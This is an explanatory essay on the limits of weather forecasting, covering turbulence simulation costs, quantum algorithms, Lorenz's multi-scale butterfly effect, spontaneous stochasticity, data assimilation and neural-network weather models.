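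Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, formally defined the idea and proved that no computation can reach the nth state of a system that satisfies the definition faster than simulating the system does. The proof doesn't establish which systems satisfy the definition, so Wolfram's claim about most systems is still a conjecture. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) observes that Wolfram seems not to say whether shortcuts don't exist or people just don't know them.

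*Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (2016) proves a related result for equations built from additions and multiplications, as Lorenz's are. It shows that a computer can solve these equations by following the solution curve, and that in general no better method exists. Particular systems can be exceptions, such as the logistic map, which has a formula that gives the value at any step without computing the earlier ones, although the formula doesn't extend the forecast.

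Irreducibility would not make forecasting impossible, because a computer can simulate the steps faster than they happen in nature. A weather model that takes an hour to simulate tomorrow's weather gives a useful forecast even if no shortcut exists.

### Every eddy in the atmosphere

Computing power becomes a serious obstacle in forecasting turbulence. A turbulent flow contains large eddies, smaller ones inside them, and so on down to a size at which viscosity smooths the motion out. The range of sizes depends on the Reynolds number, Re, which is the flow's speed times its size, divided by its viscosity. The largest eddies are about Re^(3/4) times as wide as the smallest.

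A simulation that resolves every eddy therefore needs about Re^(3/4) grid points in each direction, or Re^(9/4) in three dimensions. The number of time steps also grows as Re^(3/4), because a finer grid requires shorter steps. The total computation is the product of the two, so it grows as Re^3, the scaling that Jennings, Korzekwa and colleagues (2025) use in *An end-to-end quantum algorithm for nonlinear fluid dynamics with bounded quantum advantage*. Doubling the wind speed multiplies the computation by eight.

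*Quantum simulation of a noisy classical nonlinear dynamics* (2025) puts the Reynolds number of the atmosphere's turbulent lowest layer at about 10^8. The best full simulations had reached only 10^4 by 2020. Reaching 10^8 would take about 10^12 times as much computation.

A cubic kilometre of air moving at about 1.5 metres per second has a Reynolds number of about 10^8, and its smallest eddies are about a millimetre wide. A grid fine enough to resolve them needs 10^18 points. Following the air for the eleven minutes it takes to cross the cube needs a million time steps. If each point takes a thousand arithmetic operations per step, the total is roughly 10^27 operations.

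The fastest supercomputer on the November 2026 TOP500 list is LineShine, in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second on the standard test. At that speed, simulating eleven minutes of one cubic kilometre would take about 14 years. On a second test, closer to how fluid simulations use a computer, LineShine is a hundred times slower, and the same calculation would take about 1,400 years.

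The lowest ten kilometres of the atmosphere contain about five billion cubic kilometres of air. Simulating all of it for two weeks in the same detail would take about 10^40 operations. Even at its faster speed, LineShine would need around 10^14 years, some ten thousand times the age of the universe. A computer would have to be about 3 × 10^15 times faster to finish within the two weeks. The simulation would also need starting values at some 5 × 10^27 grid points, and measuring them would be just as impractical as the computation.

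Weather forecasters instead use models with grid cells kilometres wide and approximate the average effect of smaller eddies, which takes less computing but introduces model error. The estimate of computing power therefore applies to an exact forecast, and a useful one may need far less detail. How many days a finer grid would add to the forecast depends on how quickly errors spread from small eddies to large ones.

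### Would a quantum computer help?

Quantum computers seem well suited to enormous grids because the state of n quantum bits, or qubits, has 2^n amplitudes. An algorithm can store one number in each amplitude, so fewer than a hundred qubits would have enough for the whole millimetre grid.

Lewis, Eidenbenz and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations for Quantum Algorithms to Solve Turbulent and Chaotic Systems*, proved that chaos severely limits this approach. Two almost identical starting states, stored as amplitudes, become quantum states that overlap almost completely, and no quantum operation can make them easier to tell apart. But chaos drives the two trajectories far apart, so a correct forecast has to make the states easier to distinguish. The algorithm can do this only by starting with many copies of the state, about 1/ε if the overlap is 1 − ε.

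For a forecast of length T, the relevant difference between the starting states is about e^(−λT), and ε is proportional to the square of that difference. The number of copies therefore grows exponentially with the forecast length, as e^(2λT). The proof assumes that the system's states surround the origin and do not grow exponentially.

With the growth rate of Lorenz's model, the quantum algorithm would have to be given more than 10^77 copies of the starting state to forecast 100 time units, while an ordinary computer needs only about 40 digits. The ordinary computer can copy and read those digits as often as necessary, but the quantum algorithm cannot copy the states it receives, and each one carries little information about the tiny differences that matter. The bound thus has more to do with measurement than with computing speed. *A Quantum Path to Partial Differential Equations* (2026)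 likewise stresses that the bound depends on how the algorithm gets its starting state. It doesn't automatically apply when the data come as ordinary numbers, since a quantum computer with the digits could always run the ordinary method.

Turbulence causes a separate problem. Quantum operations are linear, but the equations of fluid flow are not. Most proposed algorithms handle this with Carleman linearisation, which treats each product of variables as a new variable. This produces an infinite list of linear equations, which the programmer has to cut short. Jennings and colleagues tested the method on simulated flows and found that above a certain Reynolds number, keeping more equations made the answer worse. The threshold was around 100 for one-dimensional flows and at least ten times higher for two-dimensional ones. They expect it to be higher still in three dimensions, but the atmosphere's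 lowest layer has a Reynolds number of 10^8.

Jennings and colleagues proved that their algorithm, where it works, can reduce the computation required by classical methods by a factor of at most Re^(9/8) in three dimensions. This factor would be a billion at a Reynolds number of 10^8, still far short of what the whole atmosphere requires. Their numerical tests in two dimensions suggest a much smaller gain, with the required computation growing as about Re^1.94 instead of Re^2.25.

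Work in 2026 has not removed the obstacle. *Simulating two-Dimensional decaying vortex structure with the Carleman-Lattice-Boltzmann method* (2026) suggests that keeping the method accurate for all times may be very hard at high Reynolds numbers. *A Demonstration of Quantum Circuit Implementation for Obstacle Flow* (2026) gives more promising results for short simulations. With a fixed number of time steps, the quantum resources needed grew only slightly as the grid got larger, so a single calculation might hold many ensemble members with slightly different starting states.

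## Is there a horizon that no measurement can extend?

Turbulent fluids such as the atmosphere probably have a forecast horizon that no measurement can extend, although nobody has proved it. In Lorenz's three-variable model, each extra digit of precision lengthens the forecast by the same amount, so a precise enough measurement can extend it to any length. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that flows with many scales of motion behave differently. Within a fixed time, two states of such a flow that differ by a small observational error would become as different as two states picked at random, and shrinking the error would not lengthen that time. An observer could not distinguish such a flow from a nondeterministic one, even if it follows deterministic rules.

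Lorenz presented the idea to a wider audience in a 1972 talk, asking in its title whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. As Palmer recounts, Lorenz said that errors in the position and strength of large low-pressure systems double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside them double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Motions of different sizes affect one another, so an error in the eddies spreads to the clouds and then to the whole storm. Someone who observed the storm perfectly at the scale of 1,000 km but missed the eddies would still eventually be unable to predict it.

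Most popular accounts of the butterfly effect describe the ordinary growth of errors in Lorenz's 1963 model, not this multi-scale effect. That model has no small eddies, so it cannot show errors spreading from small scales to large ones. The title of Palmer, Döring and Seregin's 2014 review, *The real butterfly effect*, refers to the multi-scale version from 1969.

### Each halving adds less

Palmer explains the limit with a simple series. Suppose the observations are perfect, but the weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 km wide and treats the air in each box as uniform. (The best global models had boxes of about this size in 2024.) Suppose also that its forecasts are good for seven days. A bigger computer then allows boxes half as wide. The errors now begin in smaller eddies and need some extra time to grow to the old box size. If errors grow twice as fast in the smaller eddies,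 the extra time is only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

Infinitely small boxes would therefore only double the original horizon. But each halving of the boxes' width takes 16 times as much computing, because it requires eight times as many boxes and twice as many time steps.

| Halvings | Width of boxes | Horizon | Computing, relative to the first row |
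|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 km | 7 days | 1 |
| 1 | 5 km | 10.5 days | 16 |
| 2 | 2.5 km | 12.3 days | 256 |
| 3 | 1.25 km | 13.1 days | 4,096 |
| 10 | 10 m | 10 minutes short of 14 days | 10^12 |

In Lorenz's three-variable model, a forecaster can double the length of the forecast with 16 to 32 times as much computing, and can keep doubling it for as long as the measurements allow. Here, 16 times as much computing only halves the gap between the forecast horizon and 14 days.

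Better instruments produce the same shrinking series of gains. If the model is perfect but the instruments miss everything smaller than 10 km, the first halving of the distance between instruments adds 3.5 days to the forecast range and the second adds 1.75 days. Each halving takes eight times as many instruments. The forecaster also has to improve the model and the instruments together, because errors will start at the smallest scale observed or the smallest scale modelled, whichever is larger.

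Palmer chose the numbers to make the arithmetic easy. In the standard theory of turbulence, published by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov in 1941, each halving of an eddy's width multiplies its time scale by about 0.63, not 0.5. With that factor, a series that starts at seven days adds up to 19 days. The total is finite for any fixed factor below 1, but its size depends heavily on the factor, so the series is an argument that a limit exists, not an estimate of where it lies.

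### Why the energy spectrum matters

The factor of 0.63 comes from how a turbulent flow divides its energy among eddies of different sizes. Errors in an eddy grow over roughly its turnover time, which is its width divided by the speed of the air in it. Small eddies are slower and narrower than large ones, so whether they turn over faster depends on how much energy they have.

Physicists describe this with an energy spectrum, which gives the energy at each wavenumber k. A high wavenumber means a small eddy. If the energy is proportional to k^(−p), the turnover time is proportional to k^((p−3)/2).

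In three-dimensional turbulence, p is about 5/3, so the turnover time is proportional to k^(−2/3). Halving an eddy's width doubles k and multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If p is 3, the exponent is zero and eddies of every size take the same time to turn over. Each halving then adds the same number of days, and the sum grows without limit.

Lorenz's calculation was inconsistent because it combined a −5/3 spectrum with equations for two-dimensional flow, which produce a −3 spectrum. In *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, Rotunno and Snyder (2008) replaced his equations with ones that do produce a −5/3 spectrum. Errors still spread from small scales to large ones in much the same way. The choice of spectrum affected the results much more than the choice of equations did.

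*Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that, in strictly two-dimensional flow without viscosity, interactions among many small motions can make the large-scale motion more predictable, which is the opposite of what Lorenz described.

The atmosphere resembles both cases because it is thin compared with its width. Aircraft measurements show a spectrum with a slope close to −5/3 at wavelengths below about 400 km, gradually steepening to −3 at longer wavelengths. Lorenz's argument is therefore strongest for motions up to a few hundred kilometres across. Beyond that, errors spread mainly because large storms amplify them. These storms draw their energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles, and a slight disturbance from smaller scales is enough to change how they develop.

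### Does the limit follow from the equations?

But viscosity smooths out any eddy much smaller than a millimetre, so the series has a last term. For errors below that scale, each extra digit of precision again extends the forecast by a fixed amount of time.

But that amount is tiny. In the turbulent air near the ground, the smallest eddies turn over in about a fiftieth of a second. If errors in them grow by a factor of e per turnover, each extra digit of precision adds about 0.04 seconds to the forecast, and extending it by a minute takes more than 1,300 digits. A viscous fluid may therefore have no absolute horizon but still have a practical one that no instrument could noticeably extend.

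An absolute horizon would require starting states that are arbitrarily close together to lead to clearly different states by some fixed time. This cannot happen while a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for viscous fluids, remains smooth, because reducing the starting error enough then makes the later error as small as desired. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations have an absolute horizon, and he connected the question to the then-unsolved problem of whether their smooth solutions can break down.

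In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a breakdown can occur in a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a carefully chosen smooth force. In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, making heavy use of AI, proved that a breakdown can also occur without any outside force, as Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

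These proofs make an absolute horizon possible, because the equations could not have had one if every solution had stayed smooth forever. Establishing one still requires a proof that neighbouring solutions separate by a fixed amount however close they start. Bradshaw (2024) suggests one way this might happen, in which more than one solution branches off from a singular flow.

Even that might reveal little about the weather. Schneider (2026), in *Headlines and inside stories*, pointed out that viscosity stops ordinary turbulence from concentrating its energy at ever smaller scales, so the September result has little bearing on turbulence. Kovac (2026), in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, described the forced example as too contrived to be relevant to real flows. Schneider wrote before the November proof, but the viscosity argument applies whether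 or not an outside force drives the fluid.

The evidence for a limit on weather forecasts therefore comes from simulations and actual forecasts. Palmer, Döring and Seregin concluded that this evidence supports a limit "in an asymptotic sense", meaning for errors that are small compared with a weather system but still large compared with the eddies that viscosity smooths out. They also found that the effect of small-scale errors is intermittent, so these errors ruin some forecasts much faster than others.

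### One starting state, many futures

It may seem impossible for an error to be arbitrarily small and still take only a fixed time to grow large. A rule for a single number x shows how it can happen. Let x grow at a rate equal to its own cube root:

dx/dt = x^(1/3)

If x starts at a small value δ, it reaches 1 after a time of 1.5 × (1 − δ^(2/3)). This takes 1.485 time units from a starting value of one thousandth and 1.49985 from one millionth. No positive starting value delays it beyond 1.5. In ordinary chaos, each thousandfold reduction in the starting value would add the same delay.

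The rule gives no single answer if x starts at exactly zero. The equation allows x to stay at zero forever, to grow immediately as x = (2t/3)^(3/2), or to stay at zero for any length of time and then grow in the same way. Two specks of dust in a turbulent wind separate in roughly this way, because the difference in wind speed between two points grows as the cube root of the distance between them, except at distances so small that viscosity matters.

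Palmer illustrates the difference between zero and nearly zero with a joke he credits to the physicist Michael Berry. The smaller the piece of maggot someone finds in a bitten apple, the more of the maggot they have eaten, but someone who finds no maggot may have eaten none. Similarly, forecasts made with ever smaller errors need not approach the forecast made with no error.

Spontaneous stochasticity is randomness that persists even as the noise that triggers it shrinks to zero. For a whole fluid, the idea applies to the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Mathematicians have shown that these equations have infinitely many solutions for some rough starting flows. As a real flow's Reynolds number rises, viscosity and noise both have less effect, and the flow may come to resemble a random choice among those solutions. Nobody has yet shown that this happens in a real fluid.

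### From molecules to kilometre-wide eddies

The random motion of molecules makes the velocity of any small parcel of air fluctuate slightly. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, tested whether this thermal noise alone could make turbulence unpredictable. They used values typical of the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, with eddies up to 1 km wide, wind speeds of 3.42 metres per second and a Reynolds number of about 2.28 × 10^8. The strength of the noise relative to the largest motions in their equations was only 2.6 × 10^-39.

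Full simulations with thermal noise had reached a Reynolds number of only about 500. Bandak and colleagues therefore used the much simpler Sabra shell model, which represents all the eddies of a given size with a single complex number. Each size is half the previous one, so about 20 halvings cover the range from a kilometre to a millimetre. They ran the model many times from exactly the same starting state, changing only the random noise.

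The runs diverged first in the smallest eddies and then in progressively larger ones. For eddies wider than about 10 cm, the time until randomness took over was

t = 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the width of the eddy and ε is the rate at which the turbulence loses energy, here 0.04 m²/s³. The strength of the noise does not appear in the formula.

| Width of eddy | Time until randomness takes over |
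|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2 seconds |
| 1 m | 10 seconds |
| 100 m | 3.6 minutes |
| 1 km | 17 minutes |

An eddy 1 km wide turns over in about five minutes, so the noise reached the largest scale in 3.4 turnovers. The noise's direct effect was far too weak to explain this. At a scale of a few millimetres, it was 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller than the differences between runs. Two different kinds of noise led to the same range of outcomes with the same probabilities, and without noise every run had the same outcome.

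Bandak and colleagues estimate that noise stops having this effect only if its strength falls below roughly e^(−√Re). At a Reynolds number of 2.28 × 10^8, that threshold is about 10^-6,600. The estimate is rough, but thermal noise exceeds the threshold by more than 6,500 orders of magnitude.

The shell model has no positions or directions, and therefore no clouds or storms. The team also started it from states that were already rough at nearly every scale, because a smooth flow would first have needed time to develop small eddies. They acknowledge that others still need to check the result in more realistic models. Even if the result is right, the 17 minutes apply to eddies near the ground, not to weather systems, which stay predictable for much longer.

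In classical physics, a forecaster who measured every molecule could predict the thermal noise. But quantum uncertainty makes an air molecule's path unpredictable even before its first collision, so if real air behaves like the shell model, no measurement could remove the noise.

### Do butterflies matter?

It is much less certain that a single butterfly could cause a tornado. *Butterfly effects*, a letter in Physics Today responding to Palmer, argues that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas because molecular friction dominates at such small scales and damps the disturbance. This is a reasonable objection to the butterfly story, but it doesn't remove the limit, because the molecules that damp the flap also produce thermal noise, with or without a butterfly.

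Durran and Gingrich (2014), in *Atmospheric Predictability*, make a more practical objection. They accept that small-scale errors impose a limit, but argue that large-scale errors do more damage to real forecasts. Part of their evidence is an experiment in Lorenz's 1969 paper that most later researchers had overlooked. Lorenz put a small error into the largest eddies, and predictability disappeared as quickly as in his well-known experiment, where he put an error of the same absolute size into almost the smallest eddies.

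This happens because, when the spectrum is −5/3, errors spread to smaller scales even faster than to larger ones. A slight error in a large weather pattern soon affects the smallest eddies in the model, where errors grow as large as they can before spreading back to larger scales. A researcher who looked only at where the errors first became large in relative terms would wrongly conclude that they had started in the small eddies.

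Large motions also have far more energy, so the same absolute error is a much smaller fraction of their energy. With a −5/3 spectrum, a 100% error at a wavelength of 10 km is equivalent to a 0.2% error at 400 km, because (400/10)^(−5/3) is about 0.002. This is a ratio of energies, and energy depends on the square of the speed, so the equivalent error in wind speed is nearer 5%, although Durran and Gingrich apply the 0.2% directly to wind speeds. If butterflies all over the world flapped together and produced a 100% error at a wavelength of 10 cm, the equivalent error at 400 km would be 10^-9 % in energy, or about three parts in a million in wind speed.

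They compared their version of Lorenz's model with 100-member ensemble forecasts of two winter storms on the American East Coast in 2010. The starting errors in those ensembles were largest at the largest scales, and they grew at many scales at once instead of spreading steadily from small scales to larger ones. The simple model reproduced this growth surprisingly well. When they removed all starting errors at wavelengths below 400 km from the simple model, the results after six hours were almost unchanged. When they instead removed the errors at wavelengths above 400 km, errors at a wavelength of 100 km took about 18 hours to reach the level they had otherwise reached in six.

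The model does not describe thunderstorms or the growth of large weather systems, and the comparison covered only two storms and wavelengths of roughly 40 to 1,000 km. Within that range, it suggests that better measurements of large weather patterns would improve forecasts more than a dense network of instruments to measure small eddies. Such forecasts have not yet reached the limit that Lorenz described, so measurement still matters a great deal.

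### Where the two weeks came from

The familiar two-week limit is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper, which many accounts credit for it. *Revisiting Lorenz’s and Lilly’s Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024), by Bo-Wen Shen and colleagues, traces it to an early computer model of the atmosphere that Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa built at the University of California, Los Angeles. Errors in that model doubled every five days, and a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney published the two-week estimate in 1966. Lorenz's calculation also gave a limit of slightly over two weeks, and the usual explanation is that motions smaller than 38 metres, which he left out, would add almost nothing to it.

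An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in two weeks (2.8 doublings). The simple horizon formula gives two weeks when the starting error is one-seventh of the largest possible error, and it implies that halving the starting error would have added five days. So the original two-week figure was not evidence of a horizon that measurement cannot extend, although people now often quote it as such a horizon.

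The two-week limit was also not a very definite number. In one of the panel's tests, the Northern Hemisphere retained some predictability until day 26. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen et al., 2024) quotes a later recollection that the figure became controversial and that there is "no reason that it is a fixed number". It should vary with the season, region, height above the ground and size of the weather pattern. Shen and colleagues think forecasts beyond two weeks may be possible.

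This doubt is more about how long the horizon is than whether it exists. Lorenz's argument about scales can be right even if the limit is three weeks. Simulations that start from nearly perfect observations give a better estimate of that limit than the 1966 calculations.

### When neither instruments nor computers help

If the limit is real, the choice between measurement and computing power matters less as forecasts approach it. In Palmer's series, a forecaster with a horizon of 13.1 days can gain at most another 0.9 days, however much is spent on satellites or supercomputers. Knowing the equations better would not help either, since the series already assumes they are correct.

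The forecaster can still calculate probabilities. Bandak and colleagues found that the probabilities of different outcomes in their model were predictable even though the outcomes were not. For weather models, Palmer concludes that no fixed formula can correctly represent the eddies smaller than a grid box, because the same large-scale state can lead to different futures. Modellers first used random numbers to represent these eddies in a weather forecast model in 1999, and most weather models now do the same.

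## Can computing make up for imprecise measurements?

Computing can fill in much of what instruments miss, but it can remove only part of the error in the directions where errors grow.

Weather forecasters cannot start a forecast from measurements alone. Talagrand (2010) noted in *Predictability and assimilation of observations in chaotic systems* that the model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) needed about 230 million numbers to describe the atmosphere at one moment. At the time, weather centres had only 10 to 20 million observations a day. Many came from satellites, which measure radiation and do not measure temperature or wind directly.

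Data assimilation supplies the missing numbers by combining new observations with an earlier forecast, so the precision of a starting state depends on computers as well as instruments. By 2010, ECMWF used as much computer time to assimilate one day's observations as it did to run its ten-day high-resolution forecast.

### Combining a forecast with observations

Assimilation repeats four steps:

1. Run the model forward from the last estimate to the time of the new observations.
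2. Calculate what the instruments would read if this forecast were right, and compare that with what they did read.
3. Weight the forecast and the observations by how uncertain each one is.
4. Move the forecast towards the observations accordingly, and start the next cycle from the result.

Suppose the forecast for a weather station is 20°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and the thermometer reads 17°C, with a typical error of 1 degree. The best way to combine them is to weight each by one over the square of its error, so the thermometer counts four times as much as the forecast. The combined estimate is 17.6°C, with a typical error of 0.89 degrees, which is 11% smaller than the thermometer's error.

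This procedure is called the Kalman filter. If the rules are linear and the errors follow a bell curve, no other method gives a better estimate. But a weather centre also has to know how an error in one place relates to errors everywhere else, so that it can use a pressure reading in Ireland to correct its estimate of the wind over the Atlantic. For 230 million variables, a full table of these relations would have about 5 × 10^16 entries.

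An ensemble Kalman filter runs several dozen forecasts and estimates from them how errors are correlated, so it doesn't need a full table of correlations. If the forecasts with lower pressure in Ireland also tend to have stronger winds over the Atlantic, the filter can use a pressure measurement in Ireland to correct both.

Four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var, instead fits a whole trajectory to all the observations in a window of time. The computer starts with an estimate of the state at the beginning of the window, runs the model to the end, and adds up the squared differences between the trajectory and the observations. It then runs a related set of equations backward to calculate how to change the estimate to reduce that sum, and repeats the process until the fit stops improving.

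Both methods are approximations when the rules are nonlinear. A particle filter can in principle calculate the exact probabilities by weighting each ensemble member by how well it matches the observations. According to Talagrand, however, the number of members it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. More computing could therefore still improve starting states, up to the limit set by the observations.

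### What an endless past is worth

A system with one variable shows where that limit comes from. Suppose the model is perfect, an error grows by a factor a between observations, and each observation has an independent error of typical size σ. After k steps, the error of an old observation has grown to a^k σ. Its weight relative to a new observation is therefore 1/a^(2k), and the total weight of an endless past is

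1 + 1/a² + 1/a⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 1/a²)

Dividing σ² by this total gives the variance (the typical error squared) of the best possible estimate of the present:

variance = (1 − 1/a²) σ²

The textbook *Data Assimilation* (2015) derives the same limit from the Kalman filter and shows that the filter approaches it exponentially fast from any first guess.

If errors double between observations, the total weight is 4/3, so all earlier observations together add only a third as much information as the latest one. Including them reduces the typical error from σ to 0.87σ, which lengthens the forecast by about a fifth of a doubling time.

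| Error growth between observations (a) | Observations per doubling time | Error of the best estimate | Forecast time gained, in doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.97σ | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.87σ | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 7 | 0.42σ | 1.3 |
| 1.01 | 70 | 0.14σ | 2.8 |

The larger gains in the lower rows come from observing more often, although a computer is needed to combine the observations. Once observations are frequent, each halving of the error extends the forecast by one doubling time but requires four times as many observations. The errors also have to be independent, because averaging a thousand readings won't correct a thermometer that always reads half a degree too high.

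### Missing measurements and imprecise ones

When a is less than 1, by contrast, errors shrink by themselves, so observations become more useful as they age and the error of the best estimate falls to zero. It also falls to zero when a is exactly 1, but more slowly.

In a real system, errors grow in some directions and shrink in others. *Data assimilation for chaotic dynamics* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2020) reviews proofs that, with a perfect linear model, the Kalman filter's remaining error lies entirely in the directions where errors grow or stay the same size. Experiments with nonlinear models give similar results. The forecaster has to observe the growing directions well enough to control the errors there, but errors in the shrinking directions diminish as the model runs.

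Computing can therefore make up for measurements that nobody took. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that, for typical smooth systems with finitely many variables, a long enough series of readings of just one variable determines the entire state, provided the readings contain no noise.

In many models, errors grow in only a small fraction of the possible directions. Swanson, Vautard and Pires (1998), in *Four-dimensional variational assimilation and predictability in a quasi-geostrophic model*, used a simplified three-layer atmosphere with 1,518 dimensions, where errors grow in about 100 directions. When they withheld observations of the smallest patterns, the estimate at the end of a ten-day window was just as good.

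The smallest patterns in the experiment were well over a thousand kilometres across, so it provides little evidence about small eddies. Errors in a kilometre-wide eddy near the ground grow within minutes. If observations arrive every six hours, *a* is therefore enormous, and earlier observations don't help locate the eddy now.

Model error also weakens the method, because it keeps adding errors in the shrinking directions. Carrassi and colleagues describe a test in a ten-variable chaotic model in which every step added random errors with a variance of 1. In one direction where errors shrink on average, but slowly and with frequent bursts of growth, the variance without assimilation averaged about 808. Forecasters with imperfect models therefore have to observe some directions in which errors would die out without observations if the model were perfect.

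### Reconstructing the past is easier than predicting the future

Observations made after a given moment determine the system's state at that moment far more precisely than observations made before it, because an error that doubles going forward in time halves going backward. In the one-variable example with a = 2, an observation ten steps later fixes the earlier state to within σ/1,024. Combining all the observations up to that later time reduces the error to 0.00085σ, less than a thousandth of the error in a single observation.

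But this does not improve forecasts. By the time the tenth later observation arrives, the remaining error has doubled ten times, growing by a factor of 1,024 from 0.00085σ to 0.87σ, which is the error the filter had already reached.

When errors grow in some directions and shrink in others, the most accurate estimate is for a moment inside the record, not at either end. Talagrand reports that Carlos Pires and colleagues showed this in 1996 for 4D-Var with a perfect model. At the start of the record, the remaining error lies in the shrinking directions, because there are no earlier observations to control them. At the end, where a forecast has to start, it lies in the growing directions. A reanalysis can use observations from before and after each moment, so it can estimate last year's weather more precisely than a forecaster can estimate today's.

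Judd and Smith (2001), in *Indistinguishable states I*, proved that a forecaster with a perfect model and an infinite record of past observations still cannot identify the present state of a typical chaotic system if the observations are noisy. Some other states have pasts so similar to the true state's past that the observations never rule them out. For example, suppose two states differ by one standard deviation of the measurement error, the errors follow a bell curve, and the gap between the states halves with each step back in time. By Judd and Smith's measure, the chance of failing to distinguish them is 78% with a single observation and still 72% with an endless record, because the two pasts soon become almost identical.

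The kind of noise matters even for reconstructing the past. Lalley proved in *Beneath the noise, chaos* that, for a class of strongly chaotic systems, no method can reliably recover the true trajectory from a record with bell-curve noise, however long the record is. Two trajectories can be close together in the distant past and the distant future and differ only for a short time. Since bell-curve noise can occasionally be very large, it could always account for the difference. If the noise never exceeds a small enough bound, however, recovery is possible, because any observation too far from a candidate trajectory rules that trajectory out.

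### How far back should a forecaster look?

In the one-variable example, observations more than three doubling times old carry only 1/64 of the total weight, however often observations are made. Pires and colleagues also found that about three doubling times of observations were enough in Lorenz's three-variable model, and estimated that about a week would be enough for the real atmosphere.

Swanson and colleagues tested this in their three-layer model of the atmosphere, where errors doubled about every three days. They treated one run of the model as the truth and created artificial observations by adding random errors to it every six hours. When they used 4D-Var to fit the model to ten days of these observations, the squared error of the final state was about 1/70 that of the observations, so the typical error was about eight times smaller.

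The one-variable formula predicts an improvement of roughly this size. At six-hour intervals, a is about 1.06 for the fastest-growing errors, so assimilation leaves about 11% of their variance. Errors grow in only about one fifteenth of the directions. Multiplying 11% by one fifteenth gives about 1/140 of the original squared error, which is within a factor of two of the reported result.

The ten-day window also extended forecasts by about five days compared with windows of one or two days. In a separate test, the researchers tried to predict a North Atlantic "block", a stationary weather pattern that diverts storms, repeating the forecast with 20 different sets of random observation errors. Without assimilation, the forecasts captured neither the start nor the end of the block. With a two-day window, 18 of the 20 predicted the start, but the forecasts were poor at predicting the end. With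 a ten-day window, all 20 predicted both.

Finding the right trajectory is harder over a longer window of observations. Many wrong trajectories fit the observations better than any similar trajectory does, and the search can get stuck on one of them. Swanson and colleagues lengthened the window one day at a time, using each answer as the next guess. This worked for windows of up to ten days, but at 14 days the estimate got worse again. The problem lay in the search method rather than the instruments, and observing twice as often did not fix it.

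Fitting the observations more closely does not always make the estimate more accurate. In tests that Talagrand describes, ordinary 4D-Var fitted noisy observations slightly more closely than a version restricted to the growing directions and a few others, but its estimate was further from the true state. Fitting the noise had introduced errors in the shrinking directions, where there had been none.

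All these gains assume that the model is perfect. When Swanson and colleagues added fast-growing errors to the model, windows longer than one or two days made both the starting state and the forecast worse. They estimated that three to five days might work best with the weather models of 1998. Judd and Smith (2004), in *Indistinguishable states II*, likewise found that ignoring even small flaws in a model can make estimates of the state systematically worse. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, point out that a starting state adjusted to match later data may partly compensate for errors in the model, so a close fit can hide those errors.

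### Neural networks that work from raw observations

Most AI weather models still depend on conventional assimilation. They are trained on reanalyses and start their forecasts from a state that a weather centre has estimated. Several groups have trained neural networks to use raw observations instead.

*Aardvark weather* (2024) introduced one of the first systems to use neural networks for every step from observations to forecast. One network turns observations from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons into a starting state on a grid, a second steps that state forward, and a third produces forecasts for particular places. The whole process takes about a second on four graphics processors. ECMWF's main high-resolution forecast, HRES, takes about 1,000 node-hours, where a node-hour is an hour's work by one of the computers that make up a supercomputer.

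This saves an enormous amount of computing, but Aardvark's starting states appear to be less accurate than ECMWF's. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, turned Aardvark into an ensemble and reduced its average error by 11%. On a standard score for probability forecasts, this ensemble was still 71% worse than ECMWF's after one day and 9% to 17% worse after ten. The gap was widest on the first day, when errors in the learned rules had had little time to build up, which suggests a poor starting state. The gap was also largest for pressure patterns. Weather centres estimate these partly from aircraft measurements and the bending of satellite navigation signals in the atmosphere, neither of which Aardvark uses.

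ECMWF's experimental system, GraphDOP, doesn't use reanalyses even in training. It learns from past satellite and ground measurements to predict future ones, including at places and times with no instrument, as *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) explains. Short-range rain forecasting systems already predict radar images in a similar way, but *DAWP* (2025) notes that this is harder for the whole globe because the observations are irregularly spaced. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) takes the same approach to regional forecasts, beginning with the continental United States, where observations are plentiful. A system trained this way might learn patterns that physical models represent badly, which would reduce model error and make forecasts from the same instruments more accurate.

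The best evidence that neural networks can do this comes from FuXiWeather2, a Chinese system. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FuXiWeather2* that the starting states of earlier neural systems were about as inaccurate as a conventional 36-hour forecast. Systems that estimated the state from observations alone were least precise where observations were sparse. FuXiWeather2 keeps the conventional cycle of correcting a six-hour forecast with new observations, but uses a neural network to make the correction. The network trains on the system's own forecasts so that it learns to correct their errors.

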